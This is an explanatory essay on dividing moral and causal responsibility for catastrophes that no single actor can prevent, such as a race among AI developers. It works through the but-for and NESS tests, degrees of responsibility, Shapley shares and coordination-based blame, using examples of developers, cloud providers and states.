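# Responsibility for catastrophes that no single actor can prevent

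## What does it mean that no single actor can prevent a catastrophe?

Collective harm is damage that several people, firms or states cause together. Moral philosophers, lawyers and economists have long argued over how to divide responsibility for it. The hardest cases are those in which the harm would still happen if any one contributor stopped, because the others would continue. Climate change is the familiar example, and some developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now describe their own industry in much the same way. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, Van de Poel and Sand see modern technology in general as paradoxical because it gives humanity, at least collectively, more and more control over nature and society, but also creates risks that people can barely control, if at all.

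In a simple case, four AI developers, A, B, C and D, are each building a dangerous system, and any one of these systems would be enough to cause a disaster. Developer A has second thoughts and shuts its project down, but B, C and D keep going, and the disaster happens anyway.

A made a *unilateral deviation*, which means that it changed its conduct while all the others kept to theirs. An actor is *pivotal* if its unilateral deviation would change whether the outcome occurs. A is not pivotal, and by the same reasoning neither is B, C or D. The disaster is an *overdetermined outcome*, which means that it has more contributors than it needs, so removing one would not prevent it. The four developers could prevent the disaster only by all stopping together. Each is therefore *jointly pivotal*, which means that it belongs to a smallest group whose joint deviation would prevent the outcome, though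 it is not pivotal alone.

A unilateral deviation holds the rivals' conduct fixed by definition. In a real race, B might slow down on seeing A stop, or speed up to win A's customers. These reactions matter a great deal to what A ought to do, but they don't affect whether A is pivotal in this sense.

### How contributions combine

Nobody is pivotal in this case because a single system is enough to cause the harm. If the harm instead required all four systems to interact, any developer could prevent it by stopping, so all four would be pivotal. Threshold cases fall between these extremes, where the harm requires more than one contributor but not all of them.

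One formula covers all three structures. If there are *n* contributors and the harm needs *t* of them, the smallest group able to prevent it has *n* − *t* + 1 members. A single actor is pivotal only when that number is 1, which happens when there are exactly as many contributors as the harm requires. For the four developers the results are these:

| Systems the disaster needs | Is any one developer pivotal? | Fewest developers who must stop together |
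|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 4 |
| 2 | No | 3 |
| 3 | No | 2 |
| 4 | Yes, each of them | 1 |

In threshold cases, whether an actor is pivotal depends partly on how many others are doing the same thing. If four developers are each building a system and the disaster requires two, none of them is pivotal. If two of the developers then go bankrupt, each of the remaining two becomes pivotal, although neither has changed its own project.

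The formula also works for failures to help. *Being implicated* describes a man pinned under a fallen beam in his collapsing house. Three passers-by, unaware of each other, hear his cries and walk on. Lifting the beam takes two people, so none of the three could have saved him alone, but any two of them could have. (In the formula, three people walk on, two must do so for the man to die, and the smallest group that could have prevented his death has two members.) Each passer-by seems to deserve indignation over the man's death, yet no single passer-by's indifference explains why he died. One could reply that the indignation is about ignoring the cries, which each of them did alone. But then none of them is responsible for the death, even though all three behaved badly.

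Large environmental harms are a harder case than that of the four developers, each of whom could cause the disaster alone. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) discusses herders who ruin a shared pasture by each grazing too many animals. No single herder's conduct is necessary or sufficient for the ruin. Bringing animals to a pasture is not wrong in itself, and it becomes a problem only because of what everyone else is doing.

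### Cause, blame, liability and duty

The sentence "A was responsible for the disaster" can mean several things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four of them, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. An actor is causally responsible if it was a cause of the outcome, even if it was not the only or main cause. It is morally responsible if the outcome came from its own voluntary agency, and blameworthy if it also fell short of a moral duty or of the care people owe one another. It is legally liable if the law exposes it to punishment or to a claim for compensation. It has role-responsibility if its position carries certain tasks or duties.

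Responsibility can be *backward-looking*, which covers causing, or being blamed or liable for, what has already happened, or *forward-looking*, which covers duties to help prevent a harm that may still come.

An actor can have one kind of responsibility without another. A developer whose system failed in a way nobody could have foreseen helped cause the damage but may not be to blame for it. Under strict product liability, a firm may owe compensation for a defective product without proof that it was careless. Liability can also fall on only one of several contributors. Porter and colleagues point out that after an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver bore criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures.

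The forward-looking duty to prevent harm is the easiest to separate from the others, because it may fall on someone who has caused nothing. A government that never trained a model may be the only body able to stop all four developers at once. Philosophers disagree about whether this duty should follow causation or capacity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005). They also ask whether people have an obligation to create a collective body when none exists that could act. This question matters for anyone who is only jointly pivotal. Developer A cannot prevent the disaster by stopping alone, but it can ask the other three to stop with it, or support a law that would bind them all.

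The usual conditions for blame are agency, a causal connection and knowledge. Agency means that the actor could form intentions, plan and tell right from wrong. Knowledge means that it knew, or should have known, that its conduct could lead to this kind of outcome. All four developers plausibly meet these two conditions, but the causal connection is harder to establish.

Courts commonly look for that connection by asking whether the harm would have happened but for what the defendant did. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes this but-for test as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and gives an example where it fails. An arsonist drops a match in a forest and lightning also strikes, and either is enough to start the fire. The forest would still have burned if either one had been absent, so the but-for test absurdly implies that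 neither caused the fire. The paper's own definition counts both as causes, because the fire would have depended on the match if the lightning had not struck, and vice versa.

A rival repair, popular with legal theorists, is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to some set of conditions that were actually present and together sufficient for the outcome, and if the set would not have been sufficient without it. Developer A's system passes because it was enough for the disaster when combined with the background circumstances, and those circumstances would not have been enough without any dangerous system. So if all four systems take part in the disaster, all four developers are causes of it, even though none of them is pivotal.

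Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, use this test and add a condition that is crucial for overdetermined harms. An actor must have had a reasonable way to avoid contributing to the outcome, but need not have been able to avoid the outcome itself. A bank teller who could have stopped a robbery only by risking death is not responsible for it, because that alternative was unreasonable. Developer A could simply have declined to build, so A meets the condition, whatever B, C and D would have done. On the view that blame requires the power to avoid the outcome itself, none of the four is to blame.

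### Whether, when, how likely and how bad

So far the outcome has been "a disaster happens". Describe it differently and a different set of actors may turn out to be pivotal.

*Causes and Explanations* describes a forest that gets heavy rain in April and electrical storms in May and June. Without the rain, the forest would have caught fire in May. Because of the rain, it burns in June instead. On the paper's analysis, the rain did not cause the forest fire, since the forest would have burned anyway, but it did cause the fire to happen in June rather than May.

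That verdict depends on how the analysis represents the fire, which is as a single variable with three values: no fire, fire in May, and fire in June. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) asks whether a fire delayed by rain is the same fire or a different one, and shows that the choice of variables can matter. It matters, for example, if a camper will go into the woods in June unless there is a fire in May, and the trip would start a fire. With one variable for the fire, the equations are circular, so that a fire in June appears to affect the camper's decision at the start of that month. Using separate variables for the forest in May and the forest in June removes the circularity.

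Outcomes have many features besides their timing, and different people can be responsible for different ones. Braham and van Hees imagine a hiring committee choosing among Ben and Alice, who both work on social choice theory, and Charlie, an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, and the chairman breaks it in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice shares responsibility for the fact that a social choice theorist got the job, but not for the fact that a man did. The reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie.

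Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast". If so, no single company can prevent powerful AI by declining to build it, though "nearly" leaves room for a small delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent the time making their systems safe. That plan depends largely on companies and governments slowing down together, so it is little guide to how much time one company could gain alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) held that where many actors can build powerful AI, the size of the risk depends heavily on *how* they build it. These positions are consistent, but Amodei runs an AI company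 and has an obvious interest in the claim that stopping would be futile, so that claim deserves checking against other evidence.

Pivotality is a yes-or-no matter, but the amount by which A can reduce the likelihood of disaster varies widely. Suppose each of the four systems independently has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. If A stops, it falls to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. That reduction of about 7 percentage points is large when the outcome is a catastrophe. If each system instead has a 90 per cent chance, A's withdrawal lowers the total from 99.99 to 99.9 per cent, which is almost no reduction. In general, when one of *n* developers stops, the risk falls by *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, where *p* is the chance of disaster from each system. In the case at the start of this section, *p* equals 1, so stopping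 has no benefit. Assuming independence also tends to overstate the benefit of stopping, because developers who share methods and blind spots will tend to have systems that fail together.

An actor that cannot prevent a catastrophe may also be able to make it less severe. If each system would wreck the power grid of a different country, A can spare one country by stopping, even though a catastrophe would still happen.

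If a catastrophe is described narrowly enough, every contributor could trivially have prevented it. For example, A could have prevented "the disaster that ran partly on A's computers" by withholding the computers. A new description helps only if it picks out a feature that matters morally, such as a year's delay or a million fewer deaths, and not merely whose computers were used.

### The problem of many hands

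In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson named a closely related difficulty the *problem of many hands*. So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. The usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility, and that it was better to look at what each person had caused and willed.

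How far responsibility can be traced to individuals depends on how the failure is described. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) uses the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 as an example. On a strict test, there may be nobody who caused the environmental harm, but it is possible to identify some of the people who failed to take the usual safety precautions when drilling the well. Thompson concedes that the disaster was still larger than everything for which one could fairly blame these individuals, even combined. The paper proposes investigating the failure and then appointing particular people to oversee the organisation's structure, so that it is clear who was responsible for oversight if another failure occurs.

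Ibo van de Poel and co-authors define the problem more strictly in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a book reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. They limit the problem to cases in which a collective is morally responsible for an outcome but none of its members is, which is one form of what philosophers call a responsibility void. On Thompson's version, by contrast, some individuals may be responsible but hard to identify.

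Neither version fits competing AI developers well. Thompson's officials work within one government, which can appoint someone to oversee them, but the four developers have no common superior unless a state, or several states together, provides one.

Responsibility can't be limited to pivotal actors. If it were, nobody would be responsible for the disaster that A, B, C and D cause, and people could escape responsibility for a terrible project by making sure that someone else was doing it as well. Another view is that everyone who takes part is fully responsible. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman holds roughly this view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* explains, with an exception for people such as a teenager acting under coercion. When several people push a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle, bringing in more people to push does not make each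 of them less responsible, because there is no fixed quantity of responsibility to divide among them.

Zimmerman seems right about the boulder. But if everyone is fully responsible, the ringleader of a looting mob is no more responsible than someone who stayed at its edge, and a company that led a dangerous race is no more responsible than one that joined late and reluctantly. The philosophers Joel Feinberg and Larry May prefer to assign responsibility in proportion to each member's contribution, though Feinberg admits that the proportions are often hard to determine precisely. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* offers a formal measure on which larger numbers reduce each person's responsibility: someone who votes for the winner of an 11–0 election is less responsible for the victory than someone who votes for the winner of a 6–5 election, but is still responsible to some degree.

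## How can responsibility be graded when nobody is pivotal alone?

The four developers A, B, C and D are interchangeable, so any fair measure must give them the same grade. Comparing the measures therefore requires a case where the actors' positions differ. Real AI projects need computing power, which developers often rent, and governments that let them go ahead.

Suppose that developers D1, D2 and D3 all rent their computing from the cloud provider P and need the permission of state S. Developer D4 has its own data centre and needs only the permission of another state, T. All seven actors go ahead. The developers complete four dangerous systems, any one of which is enough to cause a catastrophe, and the catastrophe happens.

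There were two routes to the catastrophe, and preventing it meant closing both. The first ran through P and S, and either could have closed it by refusing. D1, D2 and D3 could also have closed it, but only if all three had stopped. The second ran through D4 and T, and either could have closed it. Nobody could have closed both routes alone, so nobody was pivotal alone. Six groups could have closed both routes with every member needed. Four are pairs that combine P or S with D4 or T, and the other two combine D1, D2 and D3 with either D4 or T.

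Under the but-for test, therefore, none of the seven is responsible. P made three of the four systems possible, but the catastrophe would have happened without P, so P has the same status as a business that had no part in it.

### Finding the causes

The NESS test does separate P from the bakery, because under it something is a cause only if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. D1's building, P's computing and S's permission were together enough for the catastrophe, and no two of them would have been enough. So D1, P and S were all causes, and D2 and D3 pass in the same way. D4's building and T's permission form another such set. All seven actors therefore pass, but the bakery fails because any sufficient set that includes its bread would still be sufficient without it.

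Richard Wright (2021) reports in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* that academics generally accept the test, and that courts increasingly accept it once they know of it. Wright is hardly a neutral source on the test's success, since he is the legal scholar most closely associated with it.

The test has trouble with conditional plans. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees describe an assassin who poisons a victim in the morning, and another who plans to shoot the victim that afternoon only if the poisoning has not happened. The second assassin never fires, but his plan guaranteed the victim's death, so the test makes him a cause of it if applied to his plan. They advise applying the test to what people did instead. A company that stood ready to build only if D1 to D4 all failed would then not be a cause of the catastrophe,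 whatever its intentions.

What the NESS test can't do is grade. D1 and P come out as causes, and that is all.

### Counting the changes an actor would have needed

Chockler and Halpern grade causes by how far each was from being pivotal. An actor's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(k+1), where k is the fewest other changes needed to make the actor pivotal. When a candidate wins 11–0, a voter becomes pivotal only if five other voters switch, making the score 6–5. So k is 5, and each voter has a degree of 1/6. When a candidate wins 6–5, k is 0 for each of the six who voted for the winner, so each has a degree of 1. The five who voted for the loser have a degree of 0 because they did not cause the victory.

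k+1 is the size of the smallest group that includes the actor and in which every member was needed to prevent the outcome. If one system is enough to cause the disaster, A, B, C and D each have a degree of 1/4. The degree rises to 1/3 if the disaster needs two systems, 1/2 if three and 1 if all four.

In the case with suppliers and states, the steps are these:

- **P** becomes pivotal once D4 stops (or T refuses). That is one change, so P's degree is 1/2. The same holds for S.
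- **D4** becomes pivotal once P or S refuses. That is also one change, so D4's degree is 1/2, and so is T's.
- **D1** becomes pivotal only once D2 and D3 have stopped and the other route has closed. That is three changes, so D1's degree is 1/4, as are D2's and D3's.

Under the definition, imagined changes count only if, once they are made, the outcome still happens when the actor sticks to what it did and does not happen when the actor deviates. P's refusal therefore doesn't count as a shortcut for D1. It would stop D2 and D3 with one change instead of two, but D1 could not build its system either, so D1's decision would make no difference.

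These degrees are not shares of a fixed total. The seven degrees add up to 2.75, and the degrees of the six voters who win a 6–5 vote add up to 6.

How much weight can the exact fractions bear? Halpern himself calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, and mentions that 1/2ᵏ sometimes seems to fit intuition better. That version leaves P at 1/2 but drops D1 to 1/8, so P's grade is four times D1's instead of twice. Nothing in the example favours either formula. The ranking, with P above D1, survives the switch, and it deserves more trust than the ratio. (There is also some evidence that people judge in roughly this way, though they seem to notice how many routes lead to being pivotal as well as how short the shortest one is.)

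### Counting the ways an actor contributed

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, try to measure the number of routes by which an actor contributes to an outcome. They concede that no member of a single sufficient set is more of a cause than another, since the set needs each of them. But an actor can be necessary to many such sets or to few. Their index counts the sets in which an actor is necessary and divides that count by the sum of all actors' counts, so the results add up to 1.

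The strong version of the NESS test counts only sufficient sets with no surplus members. The weak version allows surplus members, as long as the actor being graded is not one of them. Both versions identify the same causes, but they can produce very different grades. Braham and van Hees imagine a committee of five in which a proposal passes if member 1 supports it, or if at least three of the other four do. All five vote in favour. The strong version gives 1/13 to member 1 and 3/13 to each of the others, which is absurd, because member 1 could have passed the proposal alone. Braham and van Hees therefore choose the weak version, which gives 11/23 to member 1 and 3/23 to each of the others.

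In the weak count for the seven actors, D1 is necessary to a set only if the set contains P and S, excludes D2 and D3, and does not contain both D4 and T. There are 3 such sets. P is necessary when the set contains S and at least one of D1, D2 and D3 (7 combinations), but not both D4 and T (3 combinations), giving 21 sets. D4 is necessary when T is present and the route through P and S is incomplete, which is true of 25 sets. The total over all seven actors is 101, so D1, D2 and D3 each get 3/101, P and S each get 21/101, and D4 and T each get 25/101.

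Under the strong count, P and S would each have received 3/11 and everyone else 1/11 each. D4 would fall from the top of the ranking to the level of D1, which is hard to accept because D4 needed only one partner to bring about the catastrophe and D1 needed two. Still, choosing between two reasonable-sounding versions of one test was enough to reorder the actors.

### Dividing the power to prevent

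The Shapley value was developed in cooperative game theory to divide the gains from working together, but it can also divide responsibility for preventing a catastrophe. If the actors stop one after another, at some point one of them stops and the catastrophe can no longer happen. An actor's share of responsibility is the proportion of all possible stopping orders in which it is that actor.

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) give an example in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*. A prisoner dies if guard 1 loads a gun and guard 2 fires it, or if guard 3 fires a gun that is already loaded. The prisoner is saved only if guard 3 and at least one other guard stop. The three guards can stop in six different orders. Guard 3's stopping saves the prisoner in the four orders where another guard has stopped before him. Guard 1's does so only in the order 3, 1, 2, and guard 2's only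 in the order 3, 2, 1. Each guard's share of responsibility is the fraction of orders in which his stopping saves the prisoner, which is 2/3 for guard 3 and 1/6 each for guards 1 and 2.

Seven actors can stop in 5,040 orders, so counting groups is quicker than listing every order. For each actor, the calculation lists the groups of other actors that could already have stopped when that actor's stopping is pivotal. It then counts each group once for every order in which exactly those actors stop before that actor.

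D1 is pivotal only if D2 and D3 have stopped, P and S have not, and D4 or T (or both) has. P is pivotal if D4 or T has stopped, S has not, and at least one of P's three customers is still building. D4 is pivotal if T has not stopped and the route through P and S is closed.

| Actors already stopped | Orders for each group | Groups for D1 | Groups for P | Groups for D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1! × 5! = 120 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
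| 2 | 2! × 4! = 48 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 3! × 3! = 36 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | 4! × 2! = 48 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 5! × 1! = 120 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Orders in which the actor tips the balance** | | **120** | **1,044** | **1,296** |
| **Share of 5,040** | | **1/42** | **29/140** | **36/140** |

D1, D2 and D3 have equal shares of about 2.4% each, P and S have equal shares of about 20.7% each, and D4 and T have equal shares of about 25.7% each. These shares are close to Braham and van Hees's weak count and rank the actors in the same order.

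Here, an actor's power to prevent a catastrophe equals its share in causing it, even if the two are different concepts. When the actors stop one after another, the catastrophe is prevented once a particular actor stops. If they instead start one after another in the reverse order, the catastrophe becomes unavoidable once that same actor starts.

Unlike 1/(k+1), the Shapley value also depends on how many other actors were equally close to being pivotal. Chockler and Halpern point out that a lone voter who decides a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both have a degree of responsibility of 1, although the second may feel entitled to say that plenty of others voted the same way. Their Shapley shares are 1 and 1/100. Because a Shapley share combines the number of equally close actors with how close each was to being pivotal, it differs much less between winning voters in 11–0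 and 6–5 elections. Their shares are 1/11 and 1/6, whereas their degrees are 1/6 and 1.

Baier and colleagues apply the method to several kinds of responsibility. *Forward* responsibility depends on what a group could have guaranteed from the start, whatever anyone else did. *Causal backward* responsibility depends on what a group could have changed given the strategies the others were following. The two give identical shares in the case of the seven actors, but they differ when someone's strategy is to follow another's lead.

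Their example is a car accident with three victims and four bystanders, each able to save one victim. Only bystander 1 helps. If the other three would have stood by no matter what, each of those three has a causal share of 1/3 in the failure to save everyone. If bystander 4 would instead have helped had bystander 3 done so, bystander 3's share rises to 2/3, and bystanders 2 and 4 have 1/6 each. Bystander 3 could then have saved everyone by choosing to help, because bystander 4 would have followed. Unilateral deviation excludes this possibility because it holds fixed the others' conduct rather than their strategies, which include how they would respond. An AI developer whose rivals would copy its restraint is in bystander 3's position.

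### Why suppliers and regulators score above their developers

Every measure that grades responsibility ranks P and S above D1, D2 and D3, because those three can replace one another. P can stop all three by refusing. If D1 refuses, P and S still have two customers who can cause the catastrophe, so D1's refusal matters only if D2 and D3 refuse too.

D4 and T have slightly higher Shapley shares than P and S for a similar reason. P's refusal is redundant if S has refused or if all three developers have stopped, whereas D4's is redundant only if T has refused. The degree of responsibility doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the fewest steps needed to make an actor pivotal, which is one for each of these four.

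The developers D1, D2 and D3 scored low because there were three of them. Their scores don't reflect what they built, so the ranking doesn't show that cloud providers are worse than the companies that build dangerous systems. If the three developers merged and continued the same three projects, the merged company could close its route by itself. Its degree would be 1/2 and its Shapley share 2/15, both the same as P's.

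A different way of grading causes could also reverse the ranking. *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) compares the oxygen in a forest with the lightning that sets it on fire. Oxygen ranks higher if causes are graded by how *necessary* they were, because there could have been no fire without it, whereas a careless smoker might well have started one without the lightning. Grading them by how close they came to being *sufficient* puts lightning first, since forests are always full of oxygen and seldom burn.

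A cloud provider is a bit like the oxygen in a fire. Renting out computers is far from sufficient for a catastrophe, since most of what customers do with them is harmless. Deciding to build a dangerous system comes much closer to being sufficient. This difference may be why someone feels that the developer D1 is more to blame than the cloud provider P, and that feeling is consistent with P having more power to prevent the catastrophe.

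Baron and colleagues go further and deny that causation comes in degrees at all. Rival theories of degrees of causation measure different things and give very different results, and Baron and colleagues see no principled way to choose among them. Where people reasonably assign different amounts of blame, some other quantity can explain the difference. If two people pour toxic waste into a lake and nearly all of one person's waste evaporates first, the other is more culpable because that person caused more pollution, which doesn't require having been "more of a cause".

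This works well for lakes, but it helps less with a single catastrophe that any of four systems would have caused in full, because there are no separate amounts to compare. Their complaint about rival measures is still fair, as the treatment of D4 under the strong and weak counts shows. The sensible response is to state what each number measures and stop calling all of them "responsibility" without qualification.

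### Blame for failing to coordinate

None of these calculations depends on how hard it would have been for P and T to act together. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) focus on this difficulty in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*.

They begin with 100 fishermen who share a lake. If at least 10 overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman expects at least 10 others to overfish, so each of them overfishes as well, and the fish die. An earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner grades people by how far they believed they could change the likelihood of the outcome, with a discount for what it would have cost them. Each fisherman rightly believed that he could change almost nothing, so each gets a grade close to zero. Yet the fishermen as a group are plainly to blame. (The degree of responsibility is not much more severe. With all 100 overfishing, 91 would have to stop, so each has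 a degree of 1/91.)

Friedenberg and Halpern therefore grade the group first. For each arrangement the group could have made, such as fines or sensors on the boats, they calculate how much less likely the outcome would have been. They multiply this difference by (N − c)/N, where c is the extra cost of the arrangement and N sets how heavily costs count. The group's blameworthiness is the highest result.

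Suppose fines would have cut the chance of losing the fish from 100 to 20 per cent, at an extra cost of a quarter of N. If no other arrangement does better, the group's blameworthiness is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. If no two fishermen speak the same language and coordinating is prohibitively expensive, the group's blameworthiness is close to 0.

They set three conditions for dividing the group's blame among its members. The individual grades must add up to the group's grade. Renaming the actors must not change their grades. And if an actor adds at least as much to the blameworthiness of every group in one scenario as in a second, its grade must be at least as high in the first. The economist Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets conditions of this kind. If the fishermen are all alike, each gets a grade of 0.006.

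Anyone who rejects the conditions can reject the result, and the first condition is the most open to doubt. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher D.E. Cooper, who compared some collective responsibility to the taste of a stew, where no particular share of the taste comes from the carrots.

The method does detect differences that the simpler measures miss. In one example, a bill needs four votes from a committee of seven, and five members vote against it. One opponent, who could have switched only at a high cost, gets a grade of about 0.073. Another, with the same beliefs but a quarter of that cost, gets 0.120. A member who voted for the bill still gets 0.022, because she could have put pressure on the others.

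The Shapley value can also give a startling result when applied to the seven actors. Suppose that the only arrangement anyone could have made without excessive sacrifice was a treaty between S and T. The Shapley value then splits all the blame equally between the two states and assigns none to P and the four developers, because adding them to a group would not have made any further arrangement possible. The states may well deserve severe criticism for failing to sign the treaty. But a grade of zero can't fully describe the blame of the companies that built the systems, because it rests on the assumption that failing to coordinate was the only thing anyone did wrong.

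### The fifth developer

Now a fifth developer, D5, starts building with its own data centre in a third state, U, which permits it. One system is still enough for the catastrophe, so there are now three routes to close. P becomes pivotal only after changes on two other routes, and D1 only after four changes.

| Actor | Degree before | Degree after | Shapley share before | Shapley share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
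| D1, D2, D3 (each) | 1/4 | 1/5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| P, S (each) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 20.7% | 12.9% |
| D4, T (each) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 25.7% | 17.2% |
| D5, U (each) | – | 1/3 | – | 17.2% |

P still rents the same computers to the same customers for the same purposes, but its grade has fallen by a third because a stranger acted recklessly.

This is the dilution problem, and it gets worse as more actors join. If 20 independent developers join instead of one, each with its own data centre and its own state, P's degree falls to 1/22 and D1's to 1/24. Everyone's degree is then tiny, and a bottleneck's is almost the same as its customer's, though the catastrophe is just as bad. Conversely, if D4 had decided not to take part in the original case, its good conduct would have made P look worse, because P and S would have become pivotal and their degrees would have doubled to 1.

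This is correct as a measure of power. P does need more partners to prevent the catastrophe once D5 arrives, and could prevent it alone once D4 has stopped. A regulator looking for the fewest actors whose cooperation it needs would want a number that changes in this way. "Degree of criticality" would probably have been a better name for what Chockler and Halpern define, a possibility they raise themselves.

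As a measure of blame, dilution is much harder to defend. If P was wrong to supply D1, D2 and D3 without asking what they were building, it was just as wrong after D5 began. D4 could also lower its own degree of responsibility by encouraging imitators. The formula prevents this if D5 could not have built anything without D4's help and the model includes that help, because D4 can then close two routes by withdrawing, and its degree returns to 1/2. But if D5 needed only a little encouragement, or would have found help elsewhere, D4's degree stays lower.

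Chockler and Halpern quote a maxim from tort law that one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink just because another also caused the injury. They test it on two children, Suzy and Billy, whose rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment. Each child's degree of responsibility is 1/2 if either rock alone would have broken the bottle, and 1 if it took both. Yet the bottle is equally broken in both cases, and it isn't obvious that the children behaved better in the first.

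Smaller shares of responsibility may deter less. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (2021) eases this worry somewhat, finding that both the NESS test and the Shapley value give injurers the best incentives to take care when they act simultaneously. The paper also gives reasons for preferring the Shapley value, but its finding does not settle the case of D5, which arrived after the others had begun.

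Part of the problem with Shapley shares is a misreading. The shares normally add up to 1, so a newcomer with any power must reduce the others' combined share. Baier and colleagues say that their values are for comparing actors within one situation, not across situations. P's fall from 20.7 to 12.9 per cent is therefore evidence that P now holds a smaller part of the total power to prevent the catastrophe, not that P has become less responsible. A fall in the degree of responsibility can't be explained this way, because the degree isn't a share.

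A newcomer's recklessness should lower estimates of what the others could have prevented, but it should not change the judgement of how badly they behaved. Under the NESS test, all seven original actors are causes both before and after D5 arrives, so the verdict on them stays the same, as blame should.

### What the numbers leave out

Chockler and Halpern deliberately left intentions and alternative actions out of their definitions. They use the example of President Truman, who was without question partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Whether he acted wrongly also depends on what else he could have done and what would have followed, which the degree of responsibility doesn't take into account. Their separate *degree of blame* accounts for what an actor should have known, but not for what the actor intended.

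In the case of the seven actors, the factors these grades leave out could easily matter more than the difference between 1/4 and 1/2. The grades would be the same if S could have stopped three projects by withholding one signature, or if D1 would have gone bankrupt by stopping. They would also be the same if P had pressed its customers for safety tests and received forged results, while D4 knew the danger and hoped to profit before anyone else noticed.

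Braham and van Hees make the same point with an example of two officers. A junior officer orders the wrongful execution of a prisoner. A senior officer, whom the soldiers would have obeyed, says nothing. The order and the silence were both necessary, so the index gives each officer half. But the senior officer had the authority to prevent the killing, and Braham and van Hees think he is clearly more responsible. They note that a causal index does not capture factors such as initiative, authority, gain and voluntariness, and conclude that it can rank people only when their conduct was otherwise equally culpable.

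*Measuring Voters' Responsibility* defines a voter's responsibility for a result as the extent to which the voter contributed to causing it. That definition is legitimate for a theory of voting, but it leaves open how guilty the voter is.

A grade of zero may also be misleading. Braham and van Hees describe a body whose five members have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, with 51 needed to pass a proposal. The two largest members and one small member vote for a proposal that will foreseeably harm someone. The small member makes no causal contribution, because the two largest have 55 votes between them and neither could pass the proposal with only the small member's help. The small member would have contributed if another small member had also voted in favour. Braham and van Hees suggest that it may still be blameworthy, because only luck kept it from being a cause. A developer whose reckless project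 happened to fail would be in much the same position.

### How the choice of variables changes the grades

Every figure so far depends on a model with seven actors, each of whom either goes ahead or stops. Other models of the same events give different grades.

The model treats P's business with its three customers as one decision. Suppose instead that P signs a separate contract with each and could cancel any of them alone. Cancelling D1's contract has the same effect as D1 stopping, so each contract has a degree of only 1/4. P therefore scores 1/2 for its policy as a whole but 1/4 for each contract. Braham and van Hees deal with this by grading each action separately and then adding up the scores for each actor. On that method, P's score drops from about 21 to about 18 per cent when its one decision is split into three contracts. S, whose permission is still a single decision, rises to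 about 24 per cent and overtakes both P and D4.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* gives an example in which one person controls 8 votes, another controls 3, and both support the winner. If each must cast all their votes together, only the person with 8 is a cause of the victory, and the other has a degree of responsibility of 0. If they can split their votes, the person with 3 would be pivotal if the larger block divided 4–4, and so has a degree of 1/2. The degree changes even though the actual votes are the same, because the second model allows for a split that never happened.

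Timing can change the grades even more. Suppose that Suzy's rock hits the bottle first and Billy's flies through empty air. In a model that records only who threw, each child has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. In a model that also records whose rock hit, Suzy has a degree of 1 and Billy has 0. Suzy's degree is 1 because the calculation holds fixed that Billy's rock did not hit, even in the scenario where Suzy never threw. Chockler and Halpern admit that this scenario is slightly odd, since Billy never misses. If the model forbids it, Suzy goes back to 1/2, but Billy stays at 0.

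The same thing would happen in an AI race. If D1's system caused the catastrophe a week before the other three were ready to, a model that included this timing would raise D1 from 1/4 to 1, along with P and S, and would drop D4 and T from 1/2 to 0. Baier and colleagues object to such verdicts. If two assassins fire at the same person, they argue, both are responsible, even if the laws of physics determine whose bullet arrives first. That seems right for the assassins, and it would be strange if a week's difference in the developers' schedules took D4 from the highest degree of responsibility to none.

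A model that leaves out an actor can miss the most important one. Suppose that all four developers in the original case, including D4, buy their chips from one manufacturer. That company could have prevented the catastrophe alone, so its degree of responsibility is 1 and its Shapley share is about 45 per cent. The other seven actors have the same degrees, 1/4 and 1/2, whether or not the model includes the manufacturer, so a reader couldn't tell from those degrees that the one pivotal actor was missing.

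Including everyone in the model does not solve the problem, as Braham and van Hees show with a puzzle from the philosopher Helen Beebee. Someone promises to water a neighbour's plant but forgets, and the plant dies. The plant would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it, so a model that included her would count her omission as a cause too. People leave her out because nobody expected her to water the plant, which is already a moral judgement.

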